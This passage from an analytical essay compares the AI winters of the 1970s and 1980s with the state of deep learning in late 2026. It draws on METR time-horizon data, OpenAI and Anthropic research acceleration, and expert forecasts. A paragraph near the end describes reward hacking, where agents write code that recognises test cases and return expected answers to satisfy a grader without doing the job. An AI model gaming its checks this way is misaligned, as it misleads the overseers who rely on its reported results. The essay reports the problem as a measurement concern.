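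| Teknowledge | Announced a switch to C at the end of 1985 | Lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988; profitable again by the end of 1994 |
| IntelliCorp | Moved its main product to Sun workstations and, in 1988, to powerful PCs | Made nearly $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year in the thesis |
| Inference | Supported PCs and IBM and DEC computers by 1989 | Survived on consulting, then sold software for call centres and went public in 1995 |
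| Neuron Data | Wrote its product in C for the Macintosh, released in 1986 | Sold AI tools to more than 10,000 licensees |
| AICorp | Released an expert-system tool for IBM's computers in 1988 | Raised $21.4 million on the stock market in June 1990 |
| Palladian | Moved one program to Apollo workstations in 1987 | Closed in May 1989 |

These results don't match the decline of the Lisp machine. IntelliCorp made a profit two years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, and investors were still willing to fund AICorp a year after that. Phillips concludes that companies that left Lisp early did better, but Teknowledge complicates this conclusion. Phillips lists it among the companies that delayed, yet elsewhere describes it as the first major expert-system firm to switch to C. Its early switch did not prevent heavy losses. Half its sales came from services, which are less profitable than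 software, and its customers could buy a competing product for $99.

Other companies failed for reasons that had little to do with hardware or AI. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial-planning program, mainly to the insurer Travelers. When Congress changed the tax laws, Travelers stopped creating tax shelters and no longer needed the program. The company's revenue fell from $8–9 million a year to $2 million "in a day".

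The use of expert systems grew while the companies struggled. The National Research Council counted 56 expert-system tools on sale by 1992, of which 29 ran on IBM-type PCs and 11 on the Macintosh. It also cites a 1997 review estimating that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use and that the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. A decade earlier, the Computer Museum had reported several hundred systems in industry. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of system, and the 12,000 could include many small programs that saved their owners little. Still, they suggest that businesses had not given up on the technology.

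The market was nevertheless much smaller than its promoters had predicted. Expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985, and a 1986 forecast put 1990 sales at $800 million. By 1997, sales had reached less than a third of that. If the 1985 and 1997 figures cover the same market, it slightly more than doubled over those 12 years after inflation. This was a failure for investors who had expected a tenfold increase in five years, but it made little difference to a company with a good use for an expert system.

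LMI's history shows that a vendor can fail even when its technology succeeds. Besides computers, LMI sold an expert system that monitored industrial processes. The team behind it left in 1986, as the company was failing, and founded Gensym. LMI went bankrupt within a year. Gensym went public in 1996 and by 1999 had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million.

John Price, a former marketing director at Neuron Data, told Phillips that a really successful AI program had to run on PCs and be simple enough for an ordinary computing department to maintain. Price thought most early AI companies, including Neuron Data, had trouble with the first requirement and never came close to meeting the second. Cheap computers made the first much easier to meet, but did not make the programs' rules easier to maintain.

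## What happened where funding continued

Some AI projects escaped both DARPA's cuts and the collapse of the Lisp machine market. Japan's government more than doubled its annual spending on the Fifth Generation project, American companies kept funding Cyc, an attempt to encode common-sense knowledge, and IBM never stopped working on speech recognition. If symbolic AI had reached a technical limit, the projects that relied on it should have stalled even with continued funding.

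### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, after its advisers had spent three years and well over 100 meetings planning it. According to a Japanese researcher's account in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), MITI wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that could perform 100 million to one billion logical inferences a second.

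The method was logic programming. A programmer writes facts and rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z", and then asks a question. The computer answers by looking for a proof, and each application of a rule counts as one inference. Several processors can share the work. For example, each can check a different candidate for Y.

The researchers began with Prolog, which tries one possibility at a time and goes back when it reaches a dead end. Prolog had no built-in way to do many things at once, so they designed a new language, GHC, and based the project's main language on it. A GHC program tests the rules that might apply, commits to one and never returns to the others. This suited parallel computers, but GHC lacked the automatic search for alternatives that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning.

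MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the Fifth Generation project in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four and nearly 25 billion in the last four. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and says the project employed about 100 young engineers.

By 1992, Japan's Fifth Generation project had built working parallel computers, an operating system for them, and experimental programs for legal reasoning, genetics and theorem proving. In the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund put the computers' speed at 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range, and called the research "a superb result".

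Other reviewers were less sure that the speed had been useful. Shapiro (1992) agreed that the project had reached its technological goals, but wrote that its applications had shown only that logic programming was practical, "not its conclusive superiority". He had hoped that commercial products would be well advanced by then. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", although he considered that an unfair way to judge basic research and expected large benefits later. The reviewers came mostly from logic programming, so their doubts are stronger evidence than their praise. Shapiro joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" had come to the evaluation workshop to wage psychological warfare on MITI's officials and keep the project's institute open.

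One explanation for the disappointing result that does not blame logic programming is that the software ran only on the project's own computers, so few outsiders could use it. Some speakers at the workshop thought the heavy investment in hardware had been a mistake, and MITI paid for two more years of work to move the software to ordinary machines. The project had made the same bet on special-purpose hardware as Symbolics, but its government budget protected it from the consequences for longer. A New York Times report from June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said that the project's path had seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the computer industry ten years later.

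The other explanation is that the plan was too rigid. The Prolog developer David Warren objected in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that fixed phases and milestones seemed to have prevented changes of direction. ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says that the institute planned each stage in detail only after seeing the results of the previous one. Both accounts can be true, since the researchers replaced Prolog but never reconsidered logic programming itself.

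Expert systems also caused concern in Japan before the American market collapsed. Many companies experimented with them, but according to Kahaner's summary, an official recalled that AI had seemed unlikely to spread further because nobody had established good techniques for developing it. In 1986 the project's organisers set up a centre to study the problem. Japan had suffered no funding shock, so this is fairly good evidence that the method caused the difficulty.

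### Cyc and the cost of common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation. Lenat (1995) argued that programs could not learn much from text because they needed common sense to understand it. For example, Japanese has different words for hot and cold water, so someone translating a sentence about pouring water into a teacup has to know whether the water is hot. Lenat planned to write about a million statements by hand so that the program could then learn the rest by reading.

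His staff kept diaries, visited shops, went through the Yellow Pages and interviewed small children. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, they finally gave up on most of these methods and relied on introspection.

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These look like figures for the whole consortium, which had about 400 employees, of whom a few dozen worked on Cyc. Texas Monthly reports that MCC's revenue had fallen to about $40 million a year from a peak of $70 million, so ten years of revenue would have come to between $400 million and $700 million. Cyc cannot have used nearly all of that, because MCC also had a large and more productive hardware division. Estimates of Cyc's cost over its entire history are closer to $200 million.

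That is still a great deal of money for one idea, and the project met its target for writing rules. It had two million rules after ten years, according to Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*. Haigh gives a later figure of 30 million, about 3,000 times as many as XCON had in 1988.

Around 1994, Lenat said Cyc would be able to read children's books and encyclopedias in about a year. That did not happen, and some years later MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* reported that he still hoped it would eventually read unassisted. By then Cyc belonged to a separate company, Cycorp, which got about half its revenue from US government agencies and the rest from businesses, mostly for helping users find information across several databases.

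MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a more impressive use. Cyc identified a possible case of insider dealing from an organisational chart, which showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. It had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, an obvious fact that an ordinary expert system would have lacked. But for each new customer, Cycorp's staff still interviewed specialists and read documents, as knowledge engineers had done in the 1980s.

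Lenat originally estimated that entering the necessary knowledge would take 2,000 person-years. By about 2017 Cyc had used roughly that much labour, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for the missing breakthrough. Haigh suggests that the project failed partly because it was impossible to develop a single consistent body of knowledge. Cyc is the clearest case of a method that fell far short of its purpose despite sustained support, though its technology was useful enough to keep a small company in business.

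MCC also paid for work on neural networks. Texas Monthly reports that many corporate clients were using the resulting software, which was especially good at reading handwriting. Neural networks therefore found customers sooner than the consortium's approach based on hand-coded knowledge.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain's Alvey programme is a less useful test because it covered so many subjects. Phillips lists knowledge-based systems, chips, software engineering and speech. A programme that broad could succeed or fail without revealing much about any one method. She adds that British researchers turned their work into start-ups less often than Americans did, which she attributes to the business climate and culture. Alvey did rebuild university departments, including Edinburgh's, but hiring more staff with the funding doesn't show that the methods had improved.

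South Korean researchers had funding during the American slump and spent much of it on a different method. *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (Shin, 2018) traces the field's growth to a group of researchers who returned in 1985, mostly after studying or working in the United States. They knew how American enthusiasm had turned to disappointment in the 1970s. Their association gave public lectures warning against hype, and its chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, complained of failures caused by "attempting to solve complicated real world problems with immature technologies".

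Kim and his colleagues chose a local problem, letting people use computers in Korean without a keyboard. Handwriting was hard to recognise because the Korean alphabet, Hangul, combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into blocks, many of which look alike. Several researchers decided that existing AI methods were wrong for the task and turned to neural networks. Lee Yil-Byung designed one that imitated how the optic nerve responds to changes over time. The results were mixed, and Lee blamed conventional computers, which could not run all parts of a network at once.

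Shin shows that government and industry both paid for this work, but gives no amounts. The number of articles published rose fairly steadily from 1981 to 2000, but the number of books sometimes fell sharply. The publication totals are also only a rough measure of AI research, because the search terms included "brain" and "neuro" and so must have picked up a good deal of medicine and biology. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* notes that AI did not always flourish in Korea either.

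South Korea's experience suggests that AI's technical problems did not have to cause a winter everywhere. Its researchers had read the same literature as those elsewhere and saw the same weaknesses in symbolic AI, but the government wanted advanced technology and the public wanted computers that worked in Korean. The researchers could change their methods without first losing their funding.

### Speech recognition after 1976

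When DARPA declined to renew its speech programme in 1976, IBM was already funding the statistical approach. James and Janet Baker had developed it as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon and moved to IBM in 1975.

Their method can be put as a formula. If A is the recorded sound, the program looks for the sequence of words W that gives the largest value of

P(W) × P(A | W).

The first term is the probability that someone would say those words, which the program estimates by counting how often words follow one another in a large body of text. The second is the probability that those words would produce that sound. Suppose a recording fits "a grade A" slightly better than "a grey day", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If "a grey day" is 20 times as common in the text, the product of its two terms is 16 times as large, so the program chooses it without needing a hand-written rule about what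 people are likely to mean. More text makes the counts more reliable, and a faster computer lets the program compare more sequences.

IBM's mainframe took an hour to process a sentence. If a sentence takes about five seconds to say, the machine was roughly 700 times too slow for live dictation. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would close that gap in about 14 years, or by around 1993 if counted from 1979, when the Bakers left IBM. According to the National Research Council, the Bakers realised in late 1993 that desktop computers would soon be fast enough. The dates match partly by luck, since a desktop computer started well behind a mainframe, the vocabulary grew and the programs improved. But the estimate suggests that a second five-year programme, ending in 1981, could not have produced a practical dictation system, because computers were still at least 100 times too slow.

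Money still mattered in the meantime. The Bakers left IBM because it seemed reluctant to sell simpler products, and joined a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which quit the speech business less than three years later. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982. It survived on custom projects, government contracts and programs that required users to pause between words. DARPA became one of its sponsors in 1986. Dragon demonstrated an 8,000-word system that required pauses in 1988 and a 5,000-word system for continuous speech in 1990. In July 1997 it released a continuous-speech dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary, and IBM followed in August. The two companies together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

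DARPA's money also helped the method to spread. In the agency's 1980s programme, every group took the same annual tests and could see whose techniques did best. The National Research Council found that all the groups quickly adopted the best techniques. Critics thought the tests narrowed the range of ideas and discouraged basic research. But the tests also gave researchers a way to abandon a weak method without losing their funding, and the Fifth Generation project had no equivalent.

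### Neural networks and the price of computing

Neural networks had less support than speech recognition. The main AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s left them out or dismissed them. Elaine Rich gave them two sentences in her 1983 textbook and wrote that no attempt to train a random network had "met with any degree of success". Haigh recounts that researchers continued the work under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning, and that neural networks revived dramatically in the 2010s.

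One of the successes behind that revival was AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its designers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards for less than a week. The training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows how long the same calculation would have taken on earlier computers.

| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet once |
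|---|---|---|
| IBM 7090, on which Feigenbaum began DENDRAL in the 1960s | up to 100,000 | about 160,000 years |
| Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976 | 160 million at best | about 100 years |
| Connection Machine, 1988 | 2–10 billion | 1.6–8 years |

The first speed comes from *ARPA and SCI*. A laboratory in the late 1970s would have needed 20 Cray-1 computers, at about $8 million each, to finish the job in five years. The total of $160 million was more than ten times DARPA's 1975 budget for all its AI research, and it would have paid for only one attempt. Researchers usually need many attempts to find a design that works.

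By the end of the 1980s, computing power was a smaller obstacle. A government willing to buy dozens of Connection Machines could have trained one such network in weeks, if anyone had known the right design. But there was no collection of a million labelled photographs to train it on, and no cheap way to make one before people began posting pictures on the internet. The claim that no budget could have bought modern neural networks is therefore safe for the 1970s. For the late 1980s, it depends more on the lack of data and the number of experiments needed to find the right design than on the computation needed to train one network.

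Smaller networks needed far less data and computing power, and by the mid-1990s they were reading cheques and steering a van on the highway. Earlier funding might have brought such uses forward by several years. *Fifth Generation Computer*, a thinly sourced online encyclopedia article, says that MITI funded a neural-network project in the 1990s at about the same level as the Fifth Generation. If so, a rich sponsor did switch to the better method, but the large breakthroughs still did not come until the 2010s.

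### The cases side by side

| | Method kept improving | Method stalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Funding continued** | Statistical speech recognition at IBM and Dragon; possibly Korean handwriting recognition | Cyc; the Fifth Generation's logic programming |
| **Funding cut or scarce** | Neural networks, after a long delay | General-purpose expert systems under Strategic Computing |

Cyc and the Fifth Generation are the best evidence for a technical ceiling. Each had secure funding for about a decade and met its internal targets, Cyc for number of rules and the Fifth Generation for speed, but neither became as widely useful as its founders expected. General-purpose expert systems fit the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because DARPA ended the contracts and their builders can argue that they needed more time.

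Neural networks are the best evidence that funders can neglect a method that later succeeds. But they do not fit the funding-shock explanation exactly, because in the early 1970s there was little visible progress for funders to interrupt. Statistical speech recognition comes closer, since it was already outperforming its competitors when DARPA let its speech programme end, but the method never really lost its funding because IBM supported it.

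These are only a handful of cases, and people remember them because of how they ended. In 1982, when Exxon was leaving the speech business and Japan was starting a grand project, an observer would probably have expected speech recognition to fail and logic programming to succeed. The cases are also not independent. Warren notes that the Fifth Generation prompted both Alvey and MCC, and it helped DARPA win money for Strategic Computing. Several governments and companies were copying one another's bet on reasoning with explicit knowledge, so their disappointments amount to fewer than four separate tests.

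Progress may also have kept the funding going, rather than the reverse. IBM could have kept paying for speech research because the results were good. Where funding continued without progress, the sponsor may have chosen the wrong method. Cyc's long history is strong evidence about hand-written common sense, but it is almost no help in judging what the same $200 million would have achieved elsewhere.

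### Whether the cuts delayed better methods or made room for them

One view is that the second winter helped AI by ending the dominance of symbolic methods. Those methods did dominate the field. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, the two universities that received most of ARPA's money. Students elsewhere learned the approaches that researchers at MIT and Stanford preferred. Neural networks fell out of favour while symbolic AI was well funded, so more money for the same laboratories might have delayed their return.

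But a general cut also hurts the alternatives, which usually have fewer supporters. Dragon, a small company, relied partly on government contracts and could have gone out of business if its funders had given up on everything called AI. DARPA's cuts of the late 1980s did less harm than they might have because they spared speech recognition and machine learning.

Speech recognition and South Korea's work on handwriting also show that researchers can change methods without a winter. In speech, shared tests made the better technique hard to ignore. In South Korea, people looked beyond symbolic AI because they were working on a difficult practical problem. The Fifth Generation had more money than Dragon, and probably more than the Korean groups, but its planners had defined the project partly by its use of logic programming.

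More money for the dominant methods of the 1980s would therefore probably have produced more projects like Cyc. The money would have been better spent on modest, steady funding for neural networks and statistical methods, which might have brought handwriting readers and simple speech products to market some years earlier, but not the large networks of the 2010s. Those depended on cheap chips and vast collections of data that AI's sponsors had no practical way to buy.

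## Whether today's methods face a comparable limit

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use deep learning, which relies on large neural networks with many layers. If technical limits caused the winters, the present boom is in danger only if deep learning stalls. Symbolic AI showed warning signs before 1974 and 1987: its programs succeeded mainly on test problems, large systems became expensive to maintain, and researchers missed their own deadlines by years. In late 2026, AI still does much better on tests than in ordinary work, but maintenance is less of a burden, and progress on tests has often exceeded recent forecasts.

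Companies train large language models in two main stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. A model becomes an "agent" when its developers let it run commands and work through a task in many steps.

### Mathematics and the length of software tasks

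Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that progress has not stopped. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In September 2026, agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

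Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, argued in September that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked (in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, roughly "Is superintelligence near?"). Patel recalls similar doubts about earlier results, in which AI solved open questions that perhaps nobody had seriously attempted. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. Nobody could have scripted these proofs the way Terry Winograd could script SHRDLU's dialogue about toy blocks.

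Still, mathematics, like SHRDLU's world of blocks, has exact and complete rules, and a computer can check the answer. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a famous problem without that ability, and that AI companies mostly need experiments that work, not new theories. His answer is reasonable for AI research but less reassuring for a customer whose work no computer can check.

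For software, the usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon". It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person.

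*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives the figures for the two Anthropic Claude models below. The latest figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

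| METR estimate | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 22-fold in 19 months, doubling roughly every four months. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months.

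The individual estimates are rough. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measure with harder tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so growth through that range was easier than it looked. The models in the table had already passed that range, so this effect does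 not inflate their gains.

### The gap between tests and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Its November update also included work that needs judgement, on which models did poorly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

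OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October. The length of real tasks at which agents succeed half the time is therefore probably between two and three hours, less than a tenth of the working week measured on METR's tests. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

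But performance on real work is also improving quickly. In March the agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they finished 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees much less progress at a stricter standard of 80% success. Naam estimated the leading models' METR horizon for September at 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as the equivalent figure inside OpenAI, which works out at 12 minutes. The exact ratio is doubtful because the comparison relies on converting scores from a different index of benchmarks into METR's units. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of them are, neither an agent nor a person could do better than 80%. Even so, a 100-fold error seems unlikely, and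 a manager who wants to stop checking an agent's work cares more about performance at 80% success than at 50%.

Outside the AI companies, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. This gap could exist even if AI has not reached a limit in coding. If writing code is a third of the work in a release, doing it instantly would let a team release at most 50% more software, because people would still have to decide what to build and then test it. But customers pay for the finished product, so the slowest part of the work limits the value they get from faster coding.

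People are nevertheless giving agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of OpenAI's Codex, an agent used mainly for programming. In the first half of 2026, the number of active users grew more than fivefold. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. These figures don't show whether the agent completed the tasks, but people would probably not keep making such requests if it always failed.

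### Upkeep without hand-written rules

DEC's staff revised XCON rule by rule, whereas developers retrain or replace a neural network, and one improvement to the training can help with many subjects at once. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and generate text, which does not require a specialist in every subject.

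Reinforcement learning may bring back part of the burden of building expert systems, because someone has to supply the problems and the grader, and grading legal advice takes legal knowledge. If every occupation needs its own hand-made exercises, costs will rise with the number of occupations, much as each expert system needed a new round of interviews. Patel replies that methods developed on school mathematics and simple programs have helped in many other areas. The weak results on judgement suggest that this transfer is incomplete.

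Running the agents is also expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day. But that figure reflects how much work they give the agents, whereas DEC had to pay for maintenance just to keep XCON accurate.

### Deadlines met and missed

In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it said that, by its own assessment, it had met the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were finishing barely a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, because an intern under direction gets help. As with DARPA's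 speech programme, it would be easier to settle whether OpenAI met its goal if everyone had agreed on the test beforehand. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Some forecasters have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November, the best models had reached roughly 40 hours. Herbert Simon's 1960 predictions, by contrast, were too optimistic by decades.

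The progress forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, looks too fast or too slow depending on the measure. Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths at 80% success are more than 100 times too long for real work at OpenAI and Google. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

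### Returns to computing power

Extra computing power has helped deep learning more than it ever helped exhaustive search, where a tenfold increase might let a program look only one step further. The length of the tasks that language models can do has doubled repeatedly as companies used more computing power and found better methods. OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan found in 2020 that a model's prediction error fell smoothly as they increased the computing power used to train it, and lower error tends to improve performance on many tasks at once. But the returns diminish. In Kaplan's figures, ten times the computing power cut the error by about 11%, so halving the error would take about a million times as much.

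If better methods were no longer making up for these diminishing returns, progress at the leading companies should be slowing. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

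The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, so even the lowest figure does not show a slowdown. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

A separate METR pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is easier to inspect. Researchers randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models and eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, with a goal that was easy to measure.

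### Reasons to expect a limit

Data is one possible constraint. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pre-training "as we know it" would end, because there is only one internet. Companies have since worked around the shortage by filtering text better, generating new text and using reinforcement learning, in which a model's own attempts become training material. These methods work best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, so a shortage of data could still limit AI in work that needs judgement.

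Electricity sets a firmer limit on growth in computing power. If a company's data centres used one gigawatt and their consumption doubled every year, they would need about 1,000 gigawatts after ten years, not far short of the generating capacity of the United States. Companies probably won't reach this limit soon. In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power supplies would allow training runs about 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Companies can also get more from the power they have, as the speed-up at Anthropic suggests. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that this speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow progress later, particularly if some new methods work only in very large training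 runs.

The argument from reliability is that small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance rises to 90%. Agents can catch and correct some of their mistakes, and the growth in the length of tasks they can complete shows that they have become more dependable. But some failures are systematic. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. Retrying does not fix these consistent failures, which resemble the brittleness of expert systems.

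Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to satisfy the grader without doing the job. A programming agent might, for example, write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. METR has people look for such "reward hacks" in its own tests and rescores the runs. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, argued that most of the difficulty in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that AI research has measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Those measures may be enough to keep AI research moving, but they do not provide a way to grade management or legal advice.

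Gaming the grader is the most worrying of these problems for anyone trying to detect a limit, because it could hide one. A model trained against a weak grader could keep scoring higher after it stopped becoming more useful, much as the builders of DARPA's autonomous vehicle kept passing demonstrations without finding general solutions.

### What sceptics predicted in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared that large language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. Returns had always diminished, so the claim was correct in that sense, but it failed as a forecast of a stall because the models made their steepest gains in mathematics and software afterwards.

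AI progress also disappointed some people in the summer of 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) observed that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4 without any very large jump in ability. But Greenblatt did not predict a stall, and calculated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. The latest doubling time is shorter still, at 3.6 months (about 110 days), so the lack of a jump did not mean that progress had reached a ceiling.

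Predictions about what AI would still be unable to do have been more accurate. Patel had argued since 2025 that models were less valuable because they learned poorly on the job. In November 2026, Patel pointed out that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not work as a video editor. The sceptics were most wrong about tasks whose answers can be checked.

### Forecasts in November 2026

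Patel nonetheless now expects faster progress than he once did. On the Limitless Podcast he had given a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, by 2040. On 13 November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expects even faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

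Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Erdil put the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo, the other guest, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Kokotajlo expects this loop to speed up progress dramatically once AI can do the whole research process, probably in 2027. Erdil doubts that it would run for long with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. The evidence from Anthropic shows AI speeding up research while the company was also adding computing power, so it does not show what would happen without the added computing power.

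Erdil does not forecast a ceiling, though his view is sometimes described as sceptical. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He also now expects AGI sooner than he did in a 2025 interview with Patel, in which he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that it was about three decades away.

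### What would count as a ceiling by the end of 2028

At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizon would grow about 100-fold in two years, from a working week to about two working years. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach about 11 weeks. A horizon still below a month would therefore break sharply with both trends. The thresholds in the table are judgement calls, but they are specific enough to be proved wrong.

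| Measure | Late 2026 | Sign of a ceiling by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | About a working week | Less than a month |
| Four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided | 35% | Still below 50% |
| Effect of AI on software | Coding activity up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% | Coding activity keeps growing but releases do not |
| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | None | Still almost none |
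| OpenAI's automated researcher | Planned for March 2028 | No working system, and a new date years away |

Any one of these could have a cause other than a limit in the methods. METR might run out of tasks long enough to measure the best models, or OpenAI might give its agents harder work as they improve. If the first two measures both stalled, a limit in the methods would be the most likely cause. If METR's horizon kept growing but results in real work did not improve, the limit would be more like SHRDLU's, where the method succeeds only on problems that suit it.

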